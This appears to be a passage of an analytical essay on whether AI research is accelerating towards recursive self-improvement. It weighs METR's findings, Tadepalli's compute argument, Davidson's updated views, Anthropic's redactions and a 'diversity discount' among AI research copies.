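If software progress became 2.5 times as fast because of labor alone, labor would have to be 5.3 times what it would otherwise have been. If R&D compute also rose to 2.5 times its earlier trend, labor would need to be only 2.5 times as large. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once this compute is included. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't address Tadepalli's point, because the compute used to test research ideas is a separate input.

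The dispute affects both the size of the discount and how much it matters. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) treats the twofold acceleration as evidence against the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, because labor sped up and compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right about R&D compute, that evidence is weaker. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and considers an explosion somewhat more likely than before but far from inevitable. Davidson's views changed most on how much research labor a given improvement in AI provides. A moderate increase in capability has recently produced a large increase in quality-adjusted labor. That supports the idea that much of the gain comes from better copies, to which the discount may not apply.

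METR may have seen more direct evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of these redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at returns to running more copies or only at the overall trend.

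Another problem would remain even with better access. Anthropic's human researchers still direct much of the AI's work, and their different hunches and instructions make the copies' work more varied than it would be if the copies chose their own directions. The diversity discount could therefore be small in the autumn of 2026 and grow as people hand over more of those choices, which is when the takeoff models start their simulations.
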